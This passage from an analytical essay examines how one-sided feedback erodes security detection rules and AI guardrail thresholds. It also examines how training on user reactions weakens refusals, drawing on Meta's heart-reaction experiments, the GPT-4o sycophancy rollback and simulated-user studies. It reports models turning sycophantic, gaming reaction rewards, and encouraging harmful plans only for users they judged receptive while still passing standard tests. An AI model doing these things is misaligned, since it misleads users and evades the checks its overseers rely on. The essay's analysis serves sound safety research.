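The researchers then followed 1,584 exclusions from the day a maintainer added them. By April 2026, maintainers had removed 203 and left 1,381 in place. Some of those still in place were only a few months old, so the raw share is a poor measure of how long exclusions last. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exclusion only for as long as they could observe it. They estimate that 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least three years. About three quarters of the removals happened within a year.

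The paper describes 86.7% as a minimum because its method can count the removal of one exclusion as the removal of another. But the method can also miss removals. It records an exclusion as removed only when the rule's total number of exclusion conditions and values falls back to where it was before that exclusion was added. Suppose a rule gains an exclusion that names one program, and later another that names five. If a maintainer withdraws the first, the totals don't fall far enough for the method to record either as removed. The figure is better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low, though only a very large error would change the overall finding.

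Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U found no clear evidence that maintainers remove exclusions sooner from rules that have no backup, as they might if they reviewed exclusions according to risk. They used the labels that link Sigma rules to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The collection covers 329 techniques, 84 of which have only one rule each. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only cover for a technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where other rules covered the same technique. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

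This suggests that maintainers don't prioritize the exclusions that matter most, but the evidence is weak. Only eight exclusions in the smaller group ended, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Rule writers also choose the ATT&CK labels themselves, and some of the labels are wrong.

### One rule with 27 exclusions

The paper traces one rule in detail. The rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that handles shadow copies, the disk snapshots people use to recover lost files. Backup software loads this component routinely, and ransomware loads it just before encrypting a victim's files.

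Maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule over the years, and 24 were still in force in April 2026. They replaced the other three with new versions, including two in June 2022 that only needed a slightly different spelling of the program's name. The test counted all three as withdrawals, though the rule still ignored the same things.

The exclusions also became broader. For the first fifteen months, each one named a particular program. On 31 October 2022, a maintainer excluded three whole folders. One of these exclusions made little difference because of how the rule already worked. The other two covered the standard folders for installed software, so the rule stopped raising alerts for anything in them.

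The maintainer knew this exclusion was too broad for most users. In a comment in the rule, the maintainer advises anyone who deploys it to replace the general folder with the specific applications they use, such as their backup software. Three and a half years later, the broad exclusion was still there. Organisations that copied the rule unchanged have an exclusion that was meant as a placeholder, and nobody knows how many did so.

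### Why exclusions stay

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U propose that an exclusion removes the evidence that would lead someone to reconsider it. Analysts usually review a rule because it has fired. After a maintainer excludes a pattern, the rule still fires on other things, so it appears to work normally. If an attack later matches the excluded pattern, the rule won't fire. They offer this as an explanation that fits their data, but they did not measure it.

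Removals came early and then nearly stopped, as we would expect if people mostly notice a bad exclusion while the change is fresh in their minds. Exclusions may also persist because removing them is nobody's job. Someone dealing with a flood of alerts has a reason to add an exclusion today, but removing it later requires knowing why it was added and whether anything still depends on it.

Yet the same timing would appear if most exclusions were correct. Maintainers would fix the few mistakes early and leave the rest alone, because backup software that needed an exclusion in 2021 would still need it in 2026. The rule histories can't show which explanation is right without records from organisations that run the rules, showing whether the excluded software is still in use and what else the exclusion has hidden.

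Interviews give this explanation some support. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 professionals who write or change rules for monitoring network traffic. These professionals judged a rule mostly by how many alerts and false alarms it produced once it was running, and the researchers found "barely any feedback loop" for misses. The feedback is clearly one-sided because it reveals false alarms far more often than misses.

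Teams sometimes tighten their rules after discovering attacks that their alerts missed. Of eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied, four set off no relevant network alert. The security team learned of them in other ways, including from the owners of the affected accounts. In one case, the team wrote rules to detect cryptocurrency mining only after somebody noticed, without the help of an alert, that an intruder had used the centre's computers for it. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, an alert fired.

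### Whether the rules became weaker overall

A set of rules can accumulate exclusions without detecting less overall, because maintainers also extend rules to catch new attacks. Long and Evans studied 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and from a collection run by the software company Splunk, using GPT-5 to compare successive versions of each rule and infer the purpose of each change. They found that maintainers extended rules more often than they cut false alarms. In Sigma, 41% of revisions widened detection, 30% reduced false alarms, 12% did both, and the purpose of the rest was unclear. About 30% of the Sigma rules whose logic had changed had been both widened and narrowed at different times.

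One Splunk rule looks for new administrator accounts by combining two kinds of event. Its maintainers replaced a broad version, which could fire on either event, with a narrow one that required both. They went back to the broad version in the next revision and tried a compromise about 13 months later. Long and Evans see this as an unresolved choice between broad and narrow detection, with no information from real use to settle it.

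Their findings on timing do suggest stronger pressure from false alarms. When a Sigma rule had two false-alarm fixes in a row, the typical gap was 32 days, compared with 125 days between two successive extensions. For Splunk rules, the gaps were 110 and 187 days. This is probably because false alarms appear as soon as people use a rule, while maintainers must wait for news of a new attack before extending it.

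The study also found that when maintainers reversed a structural change to a Sigma rule in the next revision, they typically did so within about five days. This figure covers only changes that somebody undid, so it doesn't show that the system corrects itself quickly overall. *The Exclusion Ratchet* also covers the exclusions that nobody undid, which are the great majority.

The two studies are compatible because a rule can collect exclusions for years while its maintainers also update it to detect new attacks. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, "narrower" refers only to the exclusions. The evidence for threshold erosion is therefore good for a rule's exclusions but unclear for the rule as a whole.

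The evidence also comes from one public collection, Sigma. Its maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, whereas a company's own team adjusts its rules to one network and may add or remove exclusions that never appear in public. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U did not observe any organisation using the rules, or any attack that an exclusion hid. They recommend review dates and a way to decide which exclusions to check first, but they can't tell which exclusions are mistakes, because that depends on what software an organisation runs, and the rule's text doesn't include this.

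## Why complaints push a threshold one way

The security professionals whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed knew a lot about their rules' false alarms but very little about their misses. Companies that tune AI guardrails face a similar imbalance, because the two errors affect different people. If a classifier blocks a nurse's question about a drug dose, the nurse knows the question was harmless and can complain, post a screenshot or cancel a subscription. If the classifier lets through a question from someone who plans to poison a relative, that person has no reason to report it, and the relative doesn't know about the conversation.

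People do discover some misses. A parent may read a child's chat history, and a programmer will probably notice if an agent deletes the wrong folder. The imbalance is likely to be greatest when the user wants the harmful answer and the victim is someone else.

### Learning from one-sided feedback

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner that judges items one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts. If the learner is sorting good apples from rotten ones, it finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so it could keep throwing away good apples without ever finding out. For a guardrail tuned by complaints, flagging a request is like tasting an apple, because users react only to flags.

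*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two abstract examples that apply easily to guardrails. Suppose that exactly one type of request, out of endlessly many, is harmful. If the guardrail got feedback on every request, it could let everything through until its first miss, learn which type was harmful and make no more mistakes. If it gets feedback only on the requests it flags, this strategy fails because it never learns about the miss. It has to flag some requests that look harmless to check them. Now suppose that exactly one type is harmless. The guardrail can flag everything until its first false alarm, which reveals the harmless type.

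Raman and colleagues also summarise a general result from Helmbold's team. Take a method that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it gets full feedback. The team showed how to convert it into a method that needs feedback only on flags and makes, on average, at most this many mistakes over T requests:

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The formula's term for false alarms stays the same, but the term for misses grows with the number of requests. In the example with one harmful type, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1. Over a million requests, the upper limit rises from 1 mistake with full feedback to 2,000 with one-sided feedback. The team also proved a lower limit for any method, which is 250 mistakes in this example. Both limits are for the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the hardest sequence of requests.

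One-sided feedback can "cripple" classic learning methods that update themselves after each mistake, according to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007). One of the paper's examples is a spam filter whose users never check the messages it marks as spam. They see the junk that reaches their inbox but not the legitimate mail in the spam folder, so the hidden errors are false alarms, and user reports would tend to make the filter too strict.

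Researchers who study bail, lending and hiring call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime only if the judge releases that person. Likewise, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with this problem.

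In each case, the decision rule determines what evidence is available to improve it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold and sees outcomes only for those people, so changing the threshold changes the data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the same problem affects tests of a replacement, because the test data come from the system people want to improve.

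Suppose a company raises a guardrail's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Requests that score 0.6 are no longer blocked, so they stop producing complaints, whether or not they were harmless. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U proposed a similar explanation for why exclusions last. Counting blocks doesn't solve the problem either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, warns that the rates at which it allows and blocks requests are not estimates of its error rates. Estimating error rates requires cases where someone knows the right answer independently.

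Complaints are also less reliable than the feedback in the theory. Tasting an apple always shows whether it was good, but many people whose harmless requests are blocked say nothing, and someone with bad intentions can complain too.

### The best threshold

To see how far missing reports could move a threshold, it helps to start with a company that knows about every error. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. The expected costs are:

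- if the guardrail flags the request: (1 − p) × C_F
- if the guardrail lets it through: p × C_M

Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher, which is when (1 − p) × C_F ≤ p × C_M. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the simpler form used here. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

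At that threshold, the guardrail should flag a request even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless. In a similar example from Elkan, it can make sense for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Safety margins follow the same reasoning. The guardrail still wouldn't have to flag everything. In the earlier example of rare harm, only one request in 10,000 was harmful, so a request of average risk would fall well below the threshold.

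The rule assumes that the guardrail's score is a true probability, so that, for example, 30% of requests that score 0.3 are harmful. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), classifiers whose scores don't have this property often perform worse with standard thresholds. Elkan notes that some of them still rank cases in roughly the right order, so their owners can find a good threshold by experiment. For a guardrail, such an experiment needs requests already known to be harmful.

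### What happens when reports are missing

Now suppose that the people who set the threshold hear about only some of the errors. Let r_F be the share of false alarms that reach them and r_M the share of misses. If they treat these reports as complete, they will act as if a false alarm cost r_F × C_F and a miss cost r_M × C_M. Their threshold becomes:

r_F × C_F / (r_F × C_F + r_M × C_M)

In an example with invented numbers, C_F is 1, C_M is 1,000, and 5% of false alarms and 0.05% of misses reach the team. Weighted by those rates, a false alarm counts as 0.05 and a miss as 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, instead of 0.1%.

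If 1,000 requests each have a 5% chance of being harmful, on average 950 will be harmless and 50 harmful.

| Decision about the whole batch | True cost | Cost that reaches the team |
|---|---|---|
| Flag all 1,000 | 950 | 47.5 |
| Let all 1,000 through | 50,000 | 25 |

Letting the batch through does more than fifty times as much damage, but it looks less harmful. The 25 in the table is also an average over many batches, and in about 39 batches out of 40 the team would hear of none of the 50 misses.

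If the harm from each kind of error is held fixed, the result depends only on how often people report misses relative to false alarms. The next table keeps the reporting rate for false alarms at 5% and varies the rate for misses.

| Share of misses reported | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 9% |
| 0.005% | 50% |
| None | 100% |

When people report misses and false alarms at the same rate, the threshold is the same as with full information, even though 95% of errors go unreported. When they report misses at a higher rate, the drift reverses and the guardrail becomes too strict, which could happen after a heavily publicised miss. If thousands of people report the same incident and the team counts each report, misses could even carry more weight than they would with full information.

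The formula predicts that the threshold will eventually settle. With the invented numbers, a guardrail that started at 0.1% would loosen until it reached 9%, while one that started at 20% would become stricter. For the guardrail to keep loosening, something else would have to change, such as a fall in the share of misses that people report or in the team's estimate of how much harm a miss does.

A team that knew what share of false alarms and what share of misses people report could correct for the difference by giving each reported miss more weight. But the number of reports isn't enough to calculate the share for misses. The team also needs a separate estimate of all misses, for example from random audits. Companies also learn about misses from their own testing and from outside researchers, so few are likely to rely on complaints as completely as the imaginary team does.

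### Why the drift might continue

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), a well-known account of industrial accidents, suggests how an organisation might keep moving towards danger. It describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. People constantly try small changes in how they work. Managers push them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move them away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

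Rasmussen argued that several layers of protection can hide this movement, because when one layer weakens, the others usually prevent an accident. His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about matters such as cargo, passenger numbers and docking, and none of them could easily see how these decisions combined. An AI company could have the same problem if one team loosens a classifier, expecting the model's trained refusals to catch whatever gets through, while another team loosens those refusals.

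Rasmussen's argument draws on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it can't show how many organisations cut costs without drifting into danger. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports simulations that reproduce the drift he described. The simulations show that his account is coherent, but because they are built from his assumptions, they can't show that those assumptions hold in real organisations.

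Rasmussen also thought that excessive safety margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure, and that working close to a known boundary can be safer than keeping the largest possible margin. For a guardrail, this view would favour a margin whose size and purpose the company has written down over a larger one that nobody can justify when users complain.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a danger they have already noticed. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after launching at 36°F. Engineers had warned against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making process, although she had expected to find managers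 who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and tried to fix them, and the shuttle had kept coming back.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warning signs were hard to read. A flight with damage was sometimes followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Other damage was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was operating as expected. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was tolerable. Senior reviewers relied on the same engineers' analysis, so their reviews confirmed the earlier decisions.

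A company that loosens a guardrail and hears of no harm has even less evidence than NASA did, because NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after a flight. If people report 0.05% of misses, as in the example, a change that causes 1,000 extra misses will produce no reports about 61% of the time. If the team concludes from months of silence that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 1,000 times, the threshold in the example would rise from 9% to 50%.

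Vaughan's evidence comes from one agency, NASA, which always stopped flying to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The damage it came to accept was ambiguous. If AI companies behave the same way, they will fix obvious misses quickly, and any drift will mostly affect borderline requests.

### Scandals and liability

Scandals can push the threshold the other way because they make misses visible. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* provides some experimental support for this. Kunar and colleagues asked people to look for rare cancers in breast scans. When the researchers gave them feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, they began to flag too many scans.

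This pressure may not last. After Challenger, NASA introduced new rules, tracked faults more closely and promised to put safety ahead of the launch schedule. Vaughan reports that some of the improvements were later undone, and that the new safety office never received the direct authority investigators had recommended. In 2003 foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which was also lost with its crew. Engineers had seen foam strikes for years and had come to accept them. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of the decline came from ordinary forgetting, because political and budget decisions also undermined the reforms. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns work only while they continue.

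Liability could provide steadier pressure. In Elkan's banking example, the bank must cover fraudulent payments, so it has a direct reason to care about misses. Cardholders also have a reason to report fraud, since they want their money back. Fear of blame, which Baysari thought kept hospitals from turning off drug alerts, seems to work similarly.

Liability's effect on AI guardrails depends on whether anyone can connect an injury to a chatbot conversation. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' own accounts to spot declining standards in health care. Patients can help because they were present when the care went wrong. But a person poisoned by someone who consulted a chatbot was not part of that conversation and may never learn that it took place.

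### Do people look harder when harm becomes rare?

A set of psychology experiments suggests another pressure towards strictness. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

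The researchers found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening. Another group acted as an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If staff who review flagged requests or write guardrail policies behave this way, their idea of a harmful request could widen as real cases become rare, making the guardrail stricter.

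But Levari and colleagues didn't tell people whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback and analysed results from 51 people. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study. People who learned after each answer whether they had been right called fewer dots blue. Their threshold moved, but their discrimination, or ability to tell the colours apart, hardly changed.

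The researchers suggest that this happens because people without feedback notice that they are rarely saying "blue" and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about saying it. Some of this caution remained in later rounds without feedback.

Later work suggests that the widening effect is less reliable than the effect of feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, people with feedback again flagged fewer cases when disease was rare. Without feedback, the widening effect was weak and not statistically significant. Professional experience doesn't seem to keep people from missing rare targets. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare. It adds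 that real screeners can't get feedback after every decision, because nobody knows the right answer for every document.

Guardrail teams fall between the two conditions in these experiments because they get feedback, but mostly about false alarms. Lyu and colleagues told people about misses too, and people still became less willing to flag rare cases. Feedback consisting mainly of complaints would probably reduce that willingness at least as much. The widening effect is therefore more likely among staff who never see complaints, such as those who label training examples, than among staff who adjust thresholds in response to them.

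### When to expect loosening, tightening or neither

Complaints should loosen a guardrail when people report false alarms more readily than misses, the company does not correct for this imbalance, and the threshold is still below the level at which the reported harm from false alarms equals the reported harm from misses. This is most likely for answers that users want but that endanger someone else, such as help with a weapon. If the guardrail began too strict, complaints may first move the threshold towards the best level and then past it.

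The same process should tighten a guardrail when misses are easier to notice, as with spam in an inbox or fraud on a bank statement. It can also tighten a guardrail for a while after a scandal, or for longer if victims can identify the company and make it pay. A guardrail is also likely to tighten if the people it wrongly blocks can't complain or never find out.

The threshold should drift little if people report both kinds of error about equally often, or if the company corrects for the reports it doesn't receive. A company can also use complaints to find and fix particular mistakes while setting the threshold with independent tests. These conditions can differ between parts of the same product, so complaints might loosen a chatbot's biology classifier while reports from parents tighten its rules on self-harm.

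## Training a model on user reactions

A company can respond to complaints by having someone change a guardrail's threshold. It can also train the model on users' reactions, which can loosen the guardrails without anyone deciding to do so. If users dislike refusals, training the model to give more popular answers may also make it refuse less often.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Users never see most of these answers, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict how users would react, and uses its predictions as scores. The predicted user reaction is normally one score among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users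 like the answer, and explains that the weight given to each shapes how the model behaves.

Models can also be trained on users' written replies. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a model rewrite answers that users had objected to, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In the conversations they studied, 26.5% of user messages repeated a request with some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

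User reactions also matter after training, when companies run A/B tests. A company randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares the two groups' thumbs-up rates and how much they use the product. A company that releases whichever version users prefer is selecting for popularity, even if it never used thumbs-up ratings in training.

### How users react to refusals

Whether any of this weakens trained refusals depends on how people react to correct refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured reactions using existing chat logs. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data set. In seven, a refusal lowered the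 chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though one of those estimates was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

Votes show a similar dislike of refusals. Kireyev cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other answers, although Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts.

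People seem to dislike refusals even when they are justified, which makes that dislike more damaging. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the intent of the person asking explained 0.04%. People reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction, but the average stayed slightly below that of people who met no refusals.

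*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides some contrary evidence from users' follow-up messages in two large collections of real conversations. Some users praised a model for answering improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. But refusals made up less than 3% of answers, and they were about equally common among answers that drew praise, criticism or neither. Most criticism was about poor answers. These findings are compatible with Kireyev's if many users leave after a refusal, because Kireyev's method counts those users and an analysis of follow-up messages can't.

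### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The most detailed public test of this kind of training comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can add to messages from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would come back. A ten-point rise in the rate at which a user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

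The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, adding extra positive examples so that hearts made up 10% of the data. The model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. The labels probably made this worse, because any answer without a heart counted as a negative example. A correct refusal that the user accepted in silence got the same label as a bad answer.

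The researchers tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that taught this bias, but it made little difference. They left most of the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The safety and refusal figures come from separate sets of test prompts.

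| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Safety violations | False refusals | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11.4% | 14.9% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 12.7% | 14.6% | 1.28 |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to about 280 more per million messages. At a weight of 0.1, violations rose and false refusals fell, as they would with a higher threshold. But tripling the weight added no further violations, and false refusals rose most of the way back to their original level, so the guardrails don't seem to loosen steadily as the weight increases. The changes are also small, and Han and colleagues give no margins of error. If the safety test had 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

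The safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, while the heart reward scored answers to ordinary users' messages. The model could therefore have earned a reward for complying with a borderline request from an ordinary user, with no safety score to offset it.

The clearest effect was a more cheerful tone. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and the version with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn.

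Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart predictor to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of heart reactions, so it could screen out a version that users would like less. They recommend combining it with safety checks. On its own, the predictor could also block a version that users liked less because it correctly refused more requests.

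### Why a later Meta team avoided direct training on reactions

Another Meta team had a strong reason to use this signal, since its goal was to get people to chat more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built predictors for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but concluded that such predictors were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

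People often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained to predict their reactions favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewarded flattery. Reaction rates differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the type of conversation. It could also score an answer highly because the user had been in a good mood earlier in the conversation. For these reasons, the team kept only the predictors for replies and thumbs-up, and used them to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers.

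Pushing a reward too far remained a danger even with annotators' judgments. The reward model built on users' conversations rated version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but a second reward model, built on conversations with internal testers, did so in only 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, the share who engaged hardly changed (+0.05%), and those who engaged did so 2.9% less. The team also found that the model was using too many emojis. The team has since treated any score above 65% from its reward models as a warning. This was overfitting, in which a model learns to score well without pleasing people, and it isn't evidence about thumbs-up in particular or about safety.

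The false-refusal rate, which is more directly relevant to guardrails, fell from over 20% to under 5% on users' conversations across the 15 versions. On internal testers' conversations, it peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and ended at around 20%. One likely reason for the decline is that the team's annotators always had to say whether an answer was a false refusal.

Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, because when a version became too cautious, the team used the false-refusal figures to adjust the next one. They don't show the same correction for versions that became too permissive. Of the twelve measures they chart across versions, two track false refusals and none track harmful answers. Meta did require each version to pass safety tests, and its product automatically rejected unsafe messages. Still, readers can't tell from the published figures whether false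 refusals fell because the model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or because it became more permissive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user reactions helped a worse model reach the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

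The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI made the changes together, its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

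The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process had no sycophancy test to confirm their impression. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

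OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

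The episode is good evidence about agreeableness. It shows that an A/B test can favour a model that its makers consider worse, and that adding a reward can weaken the effect of existing ones. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because OpenAI's account gives no refusal rates. The company's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and a model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon while still encouraging someone to quit their medication. A model trained to agree more might also refuse less, but the episode doesn't show whether it would.

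Weakened refusals may not be corrected as quickly. OpenAI recognised the flattery problem within two days, partly from user feedback, but users are much less likely to report a dangerous answer they wanted than an overly flattering one.

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on the reactions of vulnerable people to see whether it harms them, so they use another AI model to play the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model, which behaved well in nearly all the scenarios. In one scenario, simulated users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these users.

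The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. The model learned to recognise those users from background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

Later work suggests the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on the satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom were easy to please with harmful responses. The harmful encouragement that models learned decreased with model size when the chatbot acted as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84), but increased with size when it acted as a general assistant (+0.81). In the life-coach setting, models could also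 earn high scores safely, for example through a warmer tone or more personal advice.

The training method matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and learn from the differences between them, so training mostly reinforced answers the model was already likely to give. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round. Their method gives an unusual harmful answer more chance of entering the training data if a user likes it.

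El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to as much as 1.9% in one model and from 1.0% to 1.4% in the other. Disinformation in the posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the first model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the second. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports that harmful behaviour can emerge when training rewards only persuasion, and that safeguards can reduce it.

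These experiments show that training on approval can override some of a model's safety training. They can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because the models were small and the users were simulated. The experiments mostly measured encouragement, deception and flattery. Few checked whether a model began to answer dangerous questions it used to refuse, which is the change most relevant to threshold erosion.

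### Whether a safety reward prevents the drift

Meta's safety reward did not fully prevent a rise in violations, if the small increase was real. The experiment does not show how much of a rise it prevented, because all three versions had the same safety reward.

A simple example shows why adding weighted rewards gives only partial protection. Suppose the total reward is 0.3 times a safety score, plus a user-reaction score times a weight the company chooses. The scores below are invented, and Meta's arrangement was more complicated because each reward had its own prompts.

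| Request and response | Safety score | Reaction score | Total at weight 0 | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, refused | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Borderline, answered | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Plainly harmful, refused | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Plainly harmful, answered | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With no weight on user reactions, the model gets more reward for refusing both the borderline request and the harmful one. At a weight of 0.1, it gets more for answering the borderline request but still gets more for refusing the harmful one. At 0.4, it gets more for answering both. A modest weight on user reactions would therefore loosen borderline refusals first, and tests that use only plainly harmful requests could miss the change.

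Multiplying the scores, as Yuan and colleagues did for GPT-5, avoids the worst of this, because answering the plainly harmful request would then earn nothing. It offers less protection in borderline cases, since an answer with a safety score of 0.8 keeps 80% of its helpfulness reward. But their helpfulness score also rewards safe alternatives and well-explained refusals, so the model can earn something by declining.

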